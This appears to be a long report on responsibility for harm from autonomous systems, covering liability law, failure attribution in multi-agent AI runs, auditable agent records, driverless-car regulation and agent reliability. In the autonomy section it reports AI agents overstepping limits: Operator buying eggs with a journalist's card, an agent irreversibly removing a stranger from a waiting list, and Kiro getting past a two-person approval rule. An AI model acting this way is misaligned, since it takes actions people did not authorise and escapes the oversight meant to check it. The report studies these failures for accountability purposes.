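The law can also assign responsibility without finding anyone at fault, as long as it specifies beforehand who will pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does this for US nuclear operators. As Kierans and colleagues describe, it caps their liability at the insurance available to the industry, now about $16 billion, so that victims can be compensated quickly. But the damage from a reactor accident can exceed the cap, and compensation for the Fukushima disaster in Japan has already cost several times as much. Kierans and colleagues want certified AI developers to receive a similar cap in return for documenting their safety decisions. That would encourage openness, but victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the cap.

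In simple cases, courts can clearly assign responsibility without a special law. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded the customer C$812. Medsker and Virmani point out that the case had one victim, one cause and a tribunal able to hear it, and that failures involving several connected systems rarely have all three.

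After the 2008 financial crisis, the UK Parliament found that senior bankers had avoided penalties because nobody could show who had been in charge of what. Since 2016, UK banks have had to give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities and keep a map showing that these statements together cover the whole business. The rules now apply to most financial firms. If a firm breaks a rule, regulators can fine the manager responsible for that area only if they can prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Firms must also certify each year that the staff who approve trading algorithms are fit to do so.

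In April 2018, for example, the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed and locked many customers out. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the supplier running the system was ready. He had not written the software, but he managed the relationship with the supplier. This reverses the pattern Elish describes, because the blame went to someone who knew about the duty beforehand and had the authority to delay the move. Fines like this are rare, though, and it isn't clear what "reasonable steps" a manager should take with a model whose behaviour they can't predict. In January 2026 the parliamentary committee that called for AI stress tests in finance also asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain what it expects of senior managers when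 AI causes harm.

**Developers of diagnostic software.** In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI that gives a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, and staff in an ordinary doctor's surgery can use it. Its developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the software's errors and carries malpractice insurance. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous systems should do this, on the grounds that they are best placed to manage the risk.

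In the trial that led to authorisation, the software detected 87% of patients with the disease. If 240 in every 1,000 patients have it, as in the trial, the software will miss about 31 of them. A family doctor who can't read retinal images can't catch those errors, so making the doctor liable would create the kind of crumple zone Elish describes. The developer can measure the error rate, insure against it and improve the software. But the developer's promise covers only approved uses, so the doctor remains responsible for using the software on the wrong patients or failing to act on a positive result.

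The arrangement works because the software does one thing and its developer knows how often it is wrong. The developer of a general-purpose agent doesn't know what customers will ask it to do or what permissions they will give it, so an insurer would have little basis for setting a price. Lawmakers have also begun to assign liability in advance for driverless cars, which have a narrower task than general-purpose agents.

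### Which agent made the mistake?

When AI agents work in teams, even finding out what went wrong can be difficult. One agent may plan, another search the web and a third write code, and an early mistake may not show until dozens of steps later. Researchers therefore use language models to analyze the log of a failed run and identify the agent and step that caused the failure. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

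*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films appearing in the top ten of both of two box-office rankings. One agent retrieved the correct tables. Another misread them by including the eleventh-place film and leaving out the tenth, and a later step reported five shared films instead of six. The misreading was the decisive error because the retrieval and the final answer were both faithful to what came before them.

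The standard test is Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. At its publication in 2025, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. Later methods do much better. Deng and colleagues trace how information passed from step to step before choosing the decisive one. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) converts the log into a graph that a model can explore, and *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether each agent correctly used the information it received.

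| Method | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in 2025 | All of Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | All of Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, automatically built teams | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built team | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built team | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | The same design of team, with errors that researchers inserted | 84.0% | 80.9% |

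The hand-built team accounts for only 58 of the runs, so 29.3% and 31.0% differ by a single run. The difference between 31.0% and 80.9% is far too large to be chance. The higher score comes from *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark of 12,326 failures published in 2026. To build it, researchers took successful runs, replayed each one up to a certain point, inserted an error, and kept the runs that then failed, so each failure has a known cause. Natural failures may involve several mistakes, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that they often have more than one defensible cause. Some of the low scores on natural failures may therefore reflect doubtful labels rather than poor methods. Inserted errors can also leave traces. Guo and colleagues found that a mismatch in the log revealed the inserted step in 636 of 811 runs, and they removed the revealing fields before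 testing.

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied 596 failures by agents handling simulated airline and shop customers. They replayed every run to look for an action that had made the goal impossible to reach, and found one in only 66 cases (11.1%). In the rest, the agent had stopped while it could still have succeeded. By convention, the failure in those runs is labelled at the point where the agent gave up, usually at the end. A rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. Developers should report how far a method beats that rule. Some published methods clearly beat it on other data.

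The model that reads the log can also be biased. *Verifying the Verifiers* sorted failed programming runs by whether the agent or the task itself was defective. Its best judge, a model that could run the code and the tests, agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's errors to a defective task. A company that used such a model to review its own agents would get conclusions that understated their faults.

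Even an accurate reader of logs can only infer a cause. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) want researchers to prove it by experiment. Researchers would restore the agent and its surroundings to a moment before the failure, change only the suspected cause, and let the run continue. The paper cites an experiment in which Chen and colleagues took a false statement from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. The model then pointed out the error 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Someone reading the original log would see an uncorrected mistake but could not tell that its apparent source mattered.

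Restoring a system to an earlier moment can be difficult because the saved files may omit something that affects its behavior. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system in which tools sometimes failed at random. When tools failed 20% of the time, 20 of the 24 restored copies behaved differently from the original run, although the saved files were identical. The files had left out the position of the random-number generator, and once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched. Customers who use a model over the internet may be unable to repeat a run exactly, because the provider controls the machines.

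In the benchmarks, the "responsible" agent is the one that made the decisive error, but an agent can't pay compensation or lose a licence. Identifying the agent shows what caused the failure, and a court can start from there to find the person who chose, configured or supervised it.

### Records that an auditor can use

All these methods need a log that shows what happened, and many agents don't keep one. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions that a record must meet before anyone can assign responsibility from it. Suppose that a company's agent has emailed a customer's private details to a stranger:

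| Condition | What an auditor must learn | How the record could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | It shows a database query but not what the query asked for |
| Lifecycle coverage | The circumstances | It leaves out that a rule blocked the agent's first attempt |
| Policy checkability | Whether the agent followed the rules | It has no field for human approval |
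| Responsibility attribution | Who or what set the action in motion | It names the agent that sent the email but not the one that delegated the task |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is genuine | Someone could have edited it unnoticed |

One missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however much else the system records. For example, if the system doesn't log approvals, nobody can tell whether an email lacked a required approval.

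Nian and colleagues support their case partly with a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. These findings are only indirect evidence about record-keeping, but a system that accepts unchecked commands is unlikely to keep a trustworthy log of them. They also tested a program that checked each action before the agent carried it out and signed a record of it. The program added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which shows that better records need not slow an agent much. It stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared test and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. By the calculation used earlier for aircraft software, a program that misses about 6% of similar attacks could still stop all 48. The program was more reliable at recording which agent had acted than at recording who had delegated the task.

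The third set concerns missing logs. Developers can make each agent choose its words in a slightly different statistical pattern, which an auditor with the right key can detect later. In teams of four to six agents, this method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test, with every trace of the agents' identities removed, it attributed 21% to 25% correctly, compared with 4% at most for other methods. A court could hardly rely on the method's accuracy in either test.

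A company's internal log doesn't help an outsider who receives a harmful message and wants to know whose agent sent it. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed that an agent present an identifier to the people and services it deals with, much as an aircraft carries a registration number. The identifier could lead to information about the underlying model and the person or company behind the agent. Tobin South and colleagues (2025) suggested adding a signed token that records who delegated the task and what the agent may do, building on the standards that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. Nian and colleagues note that such a token covers the moment of authorisation but not what the agent does afterwards.

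Identifiers would make it easier to establish which system acted, but would help little in finding the cause. Someone who plans to misuse an agent will leave the identifier off or steal one, so identifiers would work best if banks, shops and other services refused to deal with agents that had none. An identifier that always leads to a person also reduces privacy, because it lets others track what that person does. The audit trail for US share trading reduces this problem by giving each customer a code that only regulators can look up, and agents could use a similar scheme.

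### What changes as agents act more independently

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 types of failure and two levels of autonomy. A person took part in each step in the 453 low-autonomy incidents, and the agent led the work in the 242 high-autonomy ones. A check of records that their search had passed over suggests that they missed about 230 more incidents, but the missed incidents they examined all fit the 12 types.

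All 12 types of failure occurred at both low and high autonomy, but they took different forms. An agent that goes beyond a request at low autonomy usually produces a bad output. For example, an Asian student asked for a more professional picture, and the edited photograph lightened her skin. At high autonomy, the agent may take an action instead. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. Failures in which the agent went beyond the request made up 38% of incidents at both levels. Failures that people could see but had no time to stop made up 22% of high-autonomy incidents and 1% of low-autonomy ones. These figures cover only reported incidents, so they can't show how often each failure happens, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from their size.

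The study also gives reasons to doubt that human approval solves the problem. An agent can skip the approval step, the step may be missing for the one action that matters, or the person may come to approve everything. Kiro got past the two-person rule by inheriting an engineer's standing. Supervisors also relax when a system works well. The driver in the 2016 Tesla crash in Florida had used the driver-assistance system regularly for months. It was on for 37 minutes of his last trip, and he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

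Wang and colleagues draw three conclusions about responsibility. First, the person harmed is often not the person who gave the agent its task. For example, one agent, while testing what it could do on a booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and then could not restore their place. Second, harm is harder to undo, because the agent may destroy what people need to repair it, such as a backup. Third, when a failure depends on what people could see, stop or reverse, part of the responsibility belongs to whoever configured the system. To hold that person to account, an organisation needs a log of what the agent did and a record of who granted its permissions and who decided when it had to ask for approval.

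## Which of these practices now govern self-driving vehicles?

Lawmakers have applied more of older industries' practices to driverless cars than to any other autonomous system. Regulators can limit where the cars drive, make companies report crashes, order repairs and withdraw permission to operate. But the United States has no equivalent of aircraft certification for driving software. Manufacturers themselves certify that a vehicle meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) intervenes if it finds a defect. Some states, including California, also require permits.

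### Limits on where and how a car drives

A driverless car's main limit is its operating domain, which can specify the streets, road types, speeds and weather in which a robotaxi may drive. SAE International grades driving automation by how much a person must still do. At Level 2, the car can steer and brake, but the driver must pay attention throughout. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, and a person must take over when alerted. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over as long as the car stays within its operating domain. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs Level 4 taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas.

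An operating domain lets a company gather evidence about a limited set of conditions instead of all driving. It protects people only if the car can detect where the domain ends. A map can keep a car out of a district, but the car itself has to detect a lane that workers closed an hour ago or a street that has just flooded, because the map can't show them.

If a self-driving car meets something it can't handle, it uses a fallback, usually pulling over or stopping where it is. A car can stop far more easily than an aircraft can land, which gives the system some of the slack that Perrow's theory recommends. But a stopped car can be a hazard too, and a fallback designed for one car at a time can fail when a common cause affects many. In December 2025, for example, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a junction without working lights as a four-way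 stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. So many asked at the same time that cars waited in the road and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service.

A company can also change its whole fleet with a software update, though shared software gives every car the same faults. US law treats an update that corrects a safety defect as a recall, even if no car visits a garage. An airline needs months to inspect every fan blade, while Waymo can remove a type of road from every car's operating domain within hours.

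### The federal crash-reporting order

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. The current rules, set out in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and run until April 2028. They apply if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

| Deadline | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
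|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, someone taken to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle towed away | The same, except for tow-aways |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with property damage above $1,000, or with less damage if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | No report |

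A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The previous version of the order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that its staff often didn't follow up for several days, and that most companies contacted it directly about notable crashes anyway. It received 14 public comments on extending the order in 2026 and kept it unchanged. It expects about 5,425 reports a year of crashes involving automated driving. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*, the agency also plans a permanent regulation on crash reporting.

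The biggest flaw in the federal crash data is that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. Suppose one company has 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another has ten in one million. The first has two crashes per million miles and the second has ten, but the data would show only the crash counts.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns of other distortions in the crash data. A robotaxi company usually learns of a crash at once from the car's sensors, while the maker of a privately owned car with driver assistance may never hear of one unless the owner complains. A company with better equipment can therefore appear more dangerous. Some crashes also appear in the data more than once. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential, including whether the car was inside its operating domain. When NHTSA agrees, outsiders can't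 check whether the car stayed within that domain, which is its main limit.

The order also covers only crashes, which it defines as physical impacts, so a car that narrowly misses a child getting off a school bus doesn't trigger a report. Aviation relies on voluntary reporting to learn about near misses, but a driverless car has no pilot to file a report. Its sensors may have recorded the event, but the company decides whether anyone reviews the data.

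### Cruise

The most serious test of the reporting order began on 2 October 2023, when a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked but hit her too, then stopped. According to Cruise, its software misclassified the impact as a side collision. The taxi then began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

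CarExpert's *GM's driverless car division admits failings after pedestrian collision* reports that the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor bump because it clears the road. Here it caused harm because the car's model of the situation was wrong, much as the Mars Polar Lander's software wrongly registered a landing.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they met NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other agencies. They tried to play a 45-second video that showed it, but didn't mention the dragging aloud. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that "internet connectivity issues" kept regulators from receiving the full video. Cruise also failed to correct journalists who believed the car had simply stopped. Its first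 written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging too, though Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, notes that Cruise mentioned it in the report due after 30 days.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere and recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive and other senior managers left (OPB, *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies*, 2024).

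Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (Axios, 2024) says the firm found no intentional deception, and blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Smith points out that GM was also the firm's client, and that the firm's report omits GM's internal discussions. But in a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 in return for a deferred prosecution. A company can get a frank account of its culture by commissioning its own inquiry, but the lawyers had an obvious conflict of interest in judging intent.

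Cruise had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and California's utilities regulator $112,500. It also reached a private settlement with the injured woman, which Humanoid Liability's *Cruise Robotaxi Shutdown* puts at $8 million to $12 million. These sums were small compared with the more than $10 billion GM had invested. Losing the permit did far more damage, because it stopped Cruise from carrying passengers in driverless cars in its main market. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, so the crash was probably not the only reason.

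Under the current order, Cruise would have had five days instead of one to make its first report. It would then have had less excuse for an incomplete account, but NHTSA could have gone uninformed for longer.

### Britain's answer to who is responsible

In the United States, people hurt by a driverless car mostly rely on ordinary state law about negligence and defective products. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* decides in advance who answers for what:

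- **The authorised self-driving entity** is the company that answers for how the car drives. The government can fine it, require changes, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation.
- **The user-in-charge** is a person in the car who could take control but isn't driving. While the car drives itself, this person can't be prosecuted for the way it drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance.
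- **A licensed operator** oversees journeys in cars that have no user-in-charge, such as robotaxis.

A car may issue a transition demand, which tells the user to take over within a set time. The user's immunity lasts until that time runs out. This addresses the moral crumple zone, because a person who has had no warning can't be blamed for the car's driving. The immunity would not have protected someone in Rafaela Vasquez's position in Tempe, because it covers only authorised vehicles and Uber was testing a prototype.

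Under an earlier law, from 2018, the car's insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective.

The 2024 Act also provides for inspectors who, like accident investigators in aviation, investigate incidents to reduce future harm and do not assign blame or liability. Separately, it makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. The offence fits conduct like Cruise's.

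Authorised cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is stricter than matching the average human driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

Most of the scheme isn't yet in force. Permits for automated passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*). The provisions on user immunity are not yet in force, and the government aims to implement the Act in 2027 (*Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*). A consultation on ten draft safety principles closed in September 2026 (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). It is not yet known how well the division of responsibility works after a real crash.

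### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. Such regulations take effect at least six months after the UN notifies the participating countries, so No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026.

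The regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests than older vehicle rules do. No fixed set of tests could cover everything a car might meet on the road, and, as with aircraft software, testing alone can't establish a very low failure rate. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* sets out what manufacturers must provide:

1. **A safety management system**, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to the end of service. Auditors inspect it.
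2. **A safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.
3. **Credible tests**, including proof that any simulator behaves enough like the real world.
4. **In-service monitoring**, with reports to the authorities about critical and other significant occurrences.

A safety case for a robotaxi might claim that it won't pass a stopped school bus. The argument would be that the car recognises the bus and its signals, and stays stopped until the signals end. The evidence would include simulation and test-track results. A regulator can challenge each step, which is harder to do with a test score alone. But the manufacturer writes the argument, and it can contain a wrong assumption, like Boeing's about how quickly pilots would respond to MCAS. Once the cars are on the road, in-service reports can prove the claim false.

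The regulation doesn't bind the United States, which belongs to a different UN agreement on vehicle rules. Members of that agreement have a parallel text, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a framework built on the same idea of a safety case. If the US government voted for that text, it would have to consider adopting it but could decide not to.

### Are Waymo's cars safer than human drivers?

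Waymo publishes the mileage that the federal order leaves out. Its September 2026 figures cover 271 million miles without a human driver. Over that distance, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). The company also reported 95% fewer serious crashes (*Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, Carscoops, 2026).

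Waymo's June release covered 220 million miles. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes reductions of 94% in crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 82% in crashes that set off an airbag and 82% in crashes with any reported injury. Waymo compared its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period and counted crashes regardless of who was at fault.

In July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

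Waymo reports the number of crashes avoided and 95% confidence intervals for its crash rates. Readers can use these figures to estimate roughly how many crashes its cars had and how much chance could have affected the result. The intervals below treat the human crash rate as exactly known, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | With Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
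|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian injured | 94 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 44 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |
| All crashes in the insurers' study | 203 | 64 | 68% | 60–76% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. A bias in the human baseline could explain part of them, because people don't report every minor crash and researchers must estimate the rest. Waymo also chooses where and when its cars drive. The reduction in the independent study is smaller than the one the company reports, though the two figures may not cover the same crashes.

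An average can also hide large differences between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the insurers found crash rates 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. Austin was an exception to this pattern of lower rates, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

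Deaths are too rare to support the same kind of comparison. In 2024, about 1.2 people died on American roads per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, 271 million miles would bring about 3.3 deaths. A fleet with the same death rate would have about a 4% chance of no deaths over that distance, and about a 16% chance of no more than one. Waymo's cars have already been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo was not at fault, but a comparison that ignores fault would still include the death.

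The national rate is also a poor baseline because it includes rural roads, where deaths are more common than on city streets. Comparing Waymo with the lower city rate would require even more miles. Waymo accumulated its 271 million miles with many versions of its software, so a good fatality record would partly reflect versions it no longer uses.

### Have Waymo's fixes worked?

A low crash rate doesn't rule out a specific dangerous habit. Waymo issued recalls for several faults in the year to November 2026, including these three:

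| Fault | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Software update by 17 November 2025, then a recall of 3,067 vehicles | More violations, and a federal inquiry into whether the fix worked |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | Restrictions and corrections after incidents in May 2026 | Eleven more incidents between 1 October and 9 November |
| Not staying stopped for police hand signals | Software update before the recall notice in November 2026 | Too early to tell |

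The school-bus fault became known in September 2025, when a Waymo in Atlanta did not stay stopped for a bus with flashing red lights. NHTSA learned of it from the news media. Most of the later evidence came from Austin, where the school district had cameras on all 519 of its buses. The district counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were being picked up or dropped off. Waymo declined because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

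Most of the reported school bus violations happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The NTSB is investigating new incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, with Waymo and the school district as parties. On 6 November NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a repair was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. It is separately investigating a January crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

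The violations after the update prove that it didn't eliminate the fault, but it may have made violations less frequent. About three months of the school year came before the update, and roughly nine school months came after it. If violations had fallen from six a month to three, there would still have been 18 before the update and 27 after. Waymo's fleet was also growing, so investigators need to know how many times its cars met a stopped bus to compare the rates.

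Waymo's chief safety officer said none of the incidents involved a collision and the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes of school buses a year, a district official told School Transportation News. Twenty Waymo violations between August and early December would be just under 1% of the total for those months. Waymo's cars did better than other drivers only if they made up more than that share of the traffic meeting stopped buses, and the published figures don't show whether they did. The official also said that fewer drivers were repeat offenders. A driver may learn from a fine, but Waymo's cars repeated the violation until engineers changed the software, and some continued to pass stopped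 buses illegally after the change.

The freeway fault also recurred. After cars drove into construction zones on 18 May, Waymo halted freeway rides, made corrections, recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and later resumed freeway service. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Those three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In another incident that week, a Waymo tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents, but people work on foot in these zones.

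California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said earlier corrections had not stopped the incursions, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every other market, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo's recall of 4,488 vehicles also relies on stopping freeway rides until engineers have a lasting remedy.

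The DMV could act two days after the Burlingame incident because it controls Waymo's permit, whereas the NTSB can only make recommendations. The DMV's freeway restriction is also the strongest kind of control in the hierarchy that hospitals use, because it removes the hazard. A car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane, even if its software is bad at recognising cones. But some passengers will instead make the trip with human drivers, who crash more often on average.

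The ban lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work. Waymo had 11 incidents in 40 days, so to show with 95% confidence that new software had cut that rate by 90%, it would need about 109 days without an incident, at the same volume of freeway driving. It can't do that driving on California's freeways while the ban applies, so the DMV will have to rely at first on simulations, closed courses and driving in other states.

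## How can the damage from an AI agent's mistakes be limited?

California could keep Waymo off its freeways because freeways have clear boundaries. An AI agent's work has no such obvious boundary, since the agent may read email, run code and spend money in one task. How tightly a company needs to restrict an agent depends on how often it makes mistakes and whether anyone can predict when it will make them.

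### How reliably do agents behave?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. Only 26 of its 50 airline tasks were usable, because earlier reviewers had found errors in the rest.

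Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases. Reliability, scored as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Most agents handled faulty tools and reformatted data well, but several did much worse when the same request was reworded. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

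The researchers measured consistency separately from accuracy by scoring each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest scores 1. An agent that solves every task three times out of five is equally accurate but scores 0.04. A company could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but the second agent might fail any task, and a successful trial run is a poor predictor of its next attempt.

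The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common kind of violation.

The study covers only two kinds of work, with one software setup for each, and an AI model judged the violations. The researchers reduced randomness where they could, which may have made agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. All three companies have since released newer models, so the results show a trend up to mid-2026, not how today's best agents behave.

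Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper*, a blog post on an earlier version of the study, that agents doing high-stakes work alone would need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would fail ten times a day at 99%, but only once every 100 days at 99.999%. If agents became accurate enough, none of this might matter, because an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. The three researchers concede that a straight line through past reliability scores would reach 100% in three years, but they expect slower progress because they think each tenfold cut in failures will be about as hard as the one before.

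### An average that hides the worst case

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" in a narrow sense, for how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm that could do:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If a task has several violations, only the worst counts. If four out of 100 tasks have a low-severity violation and one has a high-severity violation, the probability of a violation is 0.05 and the average severity is (4 × 0.25 + 1) / 5 = 0.4. The score is then 1 − 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.98.

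An agent with only eight low-severity violations would also score 0.98. Over 100,000 tasks at these rates, the first agent would commit 1,000 high-severity violations and the second none. The weights are also a problem because one high-severity violation counts the same as four low-severity ones, although wiping a database can do far more damage than misfiling four documents.

Averaging safety with the other scores would hide even more. If an agent scored 0.70 for consistency, robustness and predictability, and 0.98 for safety, counting safety equally would raise its overall score from 0.70 to 0.77, even though it commits a severe violation in one task out of 100. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety separately and treat it as a hard constraint, which good results elsewhere can't offset.

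The tests also include too few runs to reveal rare disasters. Running 26 airline tasks five times each gives 130 runs. By the calculation used earlier for aircraft software, an agent that completed them all without a severe violation could still commit one in about 2% of similar tasks. The true uncertainty is larger, because the runs repeat the same few tasks. If testing can't rule out a severe mistake, someone also has to limit the damage it could do.

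### Guards

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) advise engineers to trust an AI model as little as possible, because nobody understands its inner workings well enough to show that it has no serious faults. Engineers can instead rely on a guard, a simpler, separately checked component that blocks or overrides a complex system's unsafe actions. One of the paper's examples is a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. An AI system can fly the drone while ordinary navigation software compares its position with the boundary and takes over when necessary. If the guard works, the drone stays within that airspace no matter what mistakes the AI makes.

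A guard could also prevent some of the most common violations in the airline tests. A few lines of conventional code can reject any refund larger than the price the customer paid. The code doesn't have to understand the conversation, and engineers can test it thoroughly.

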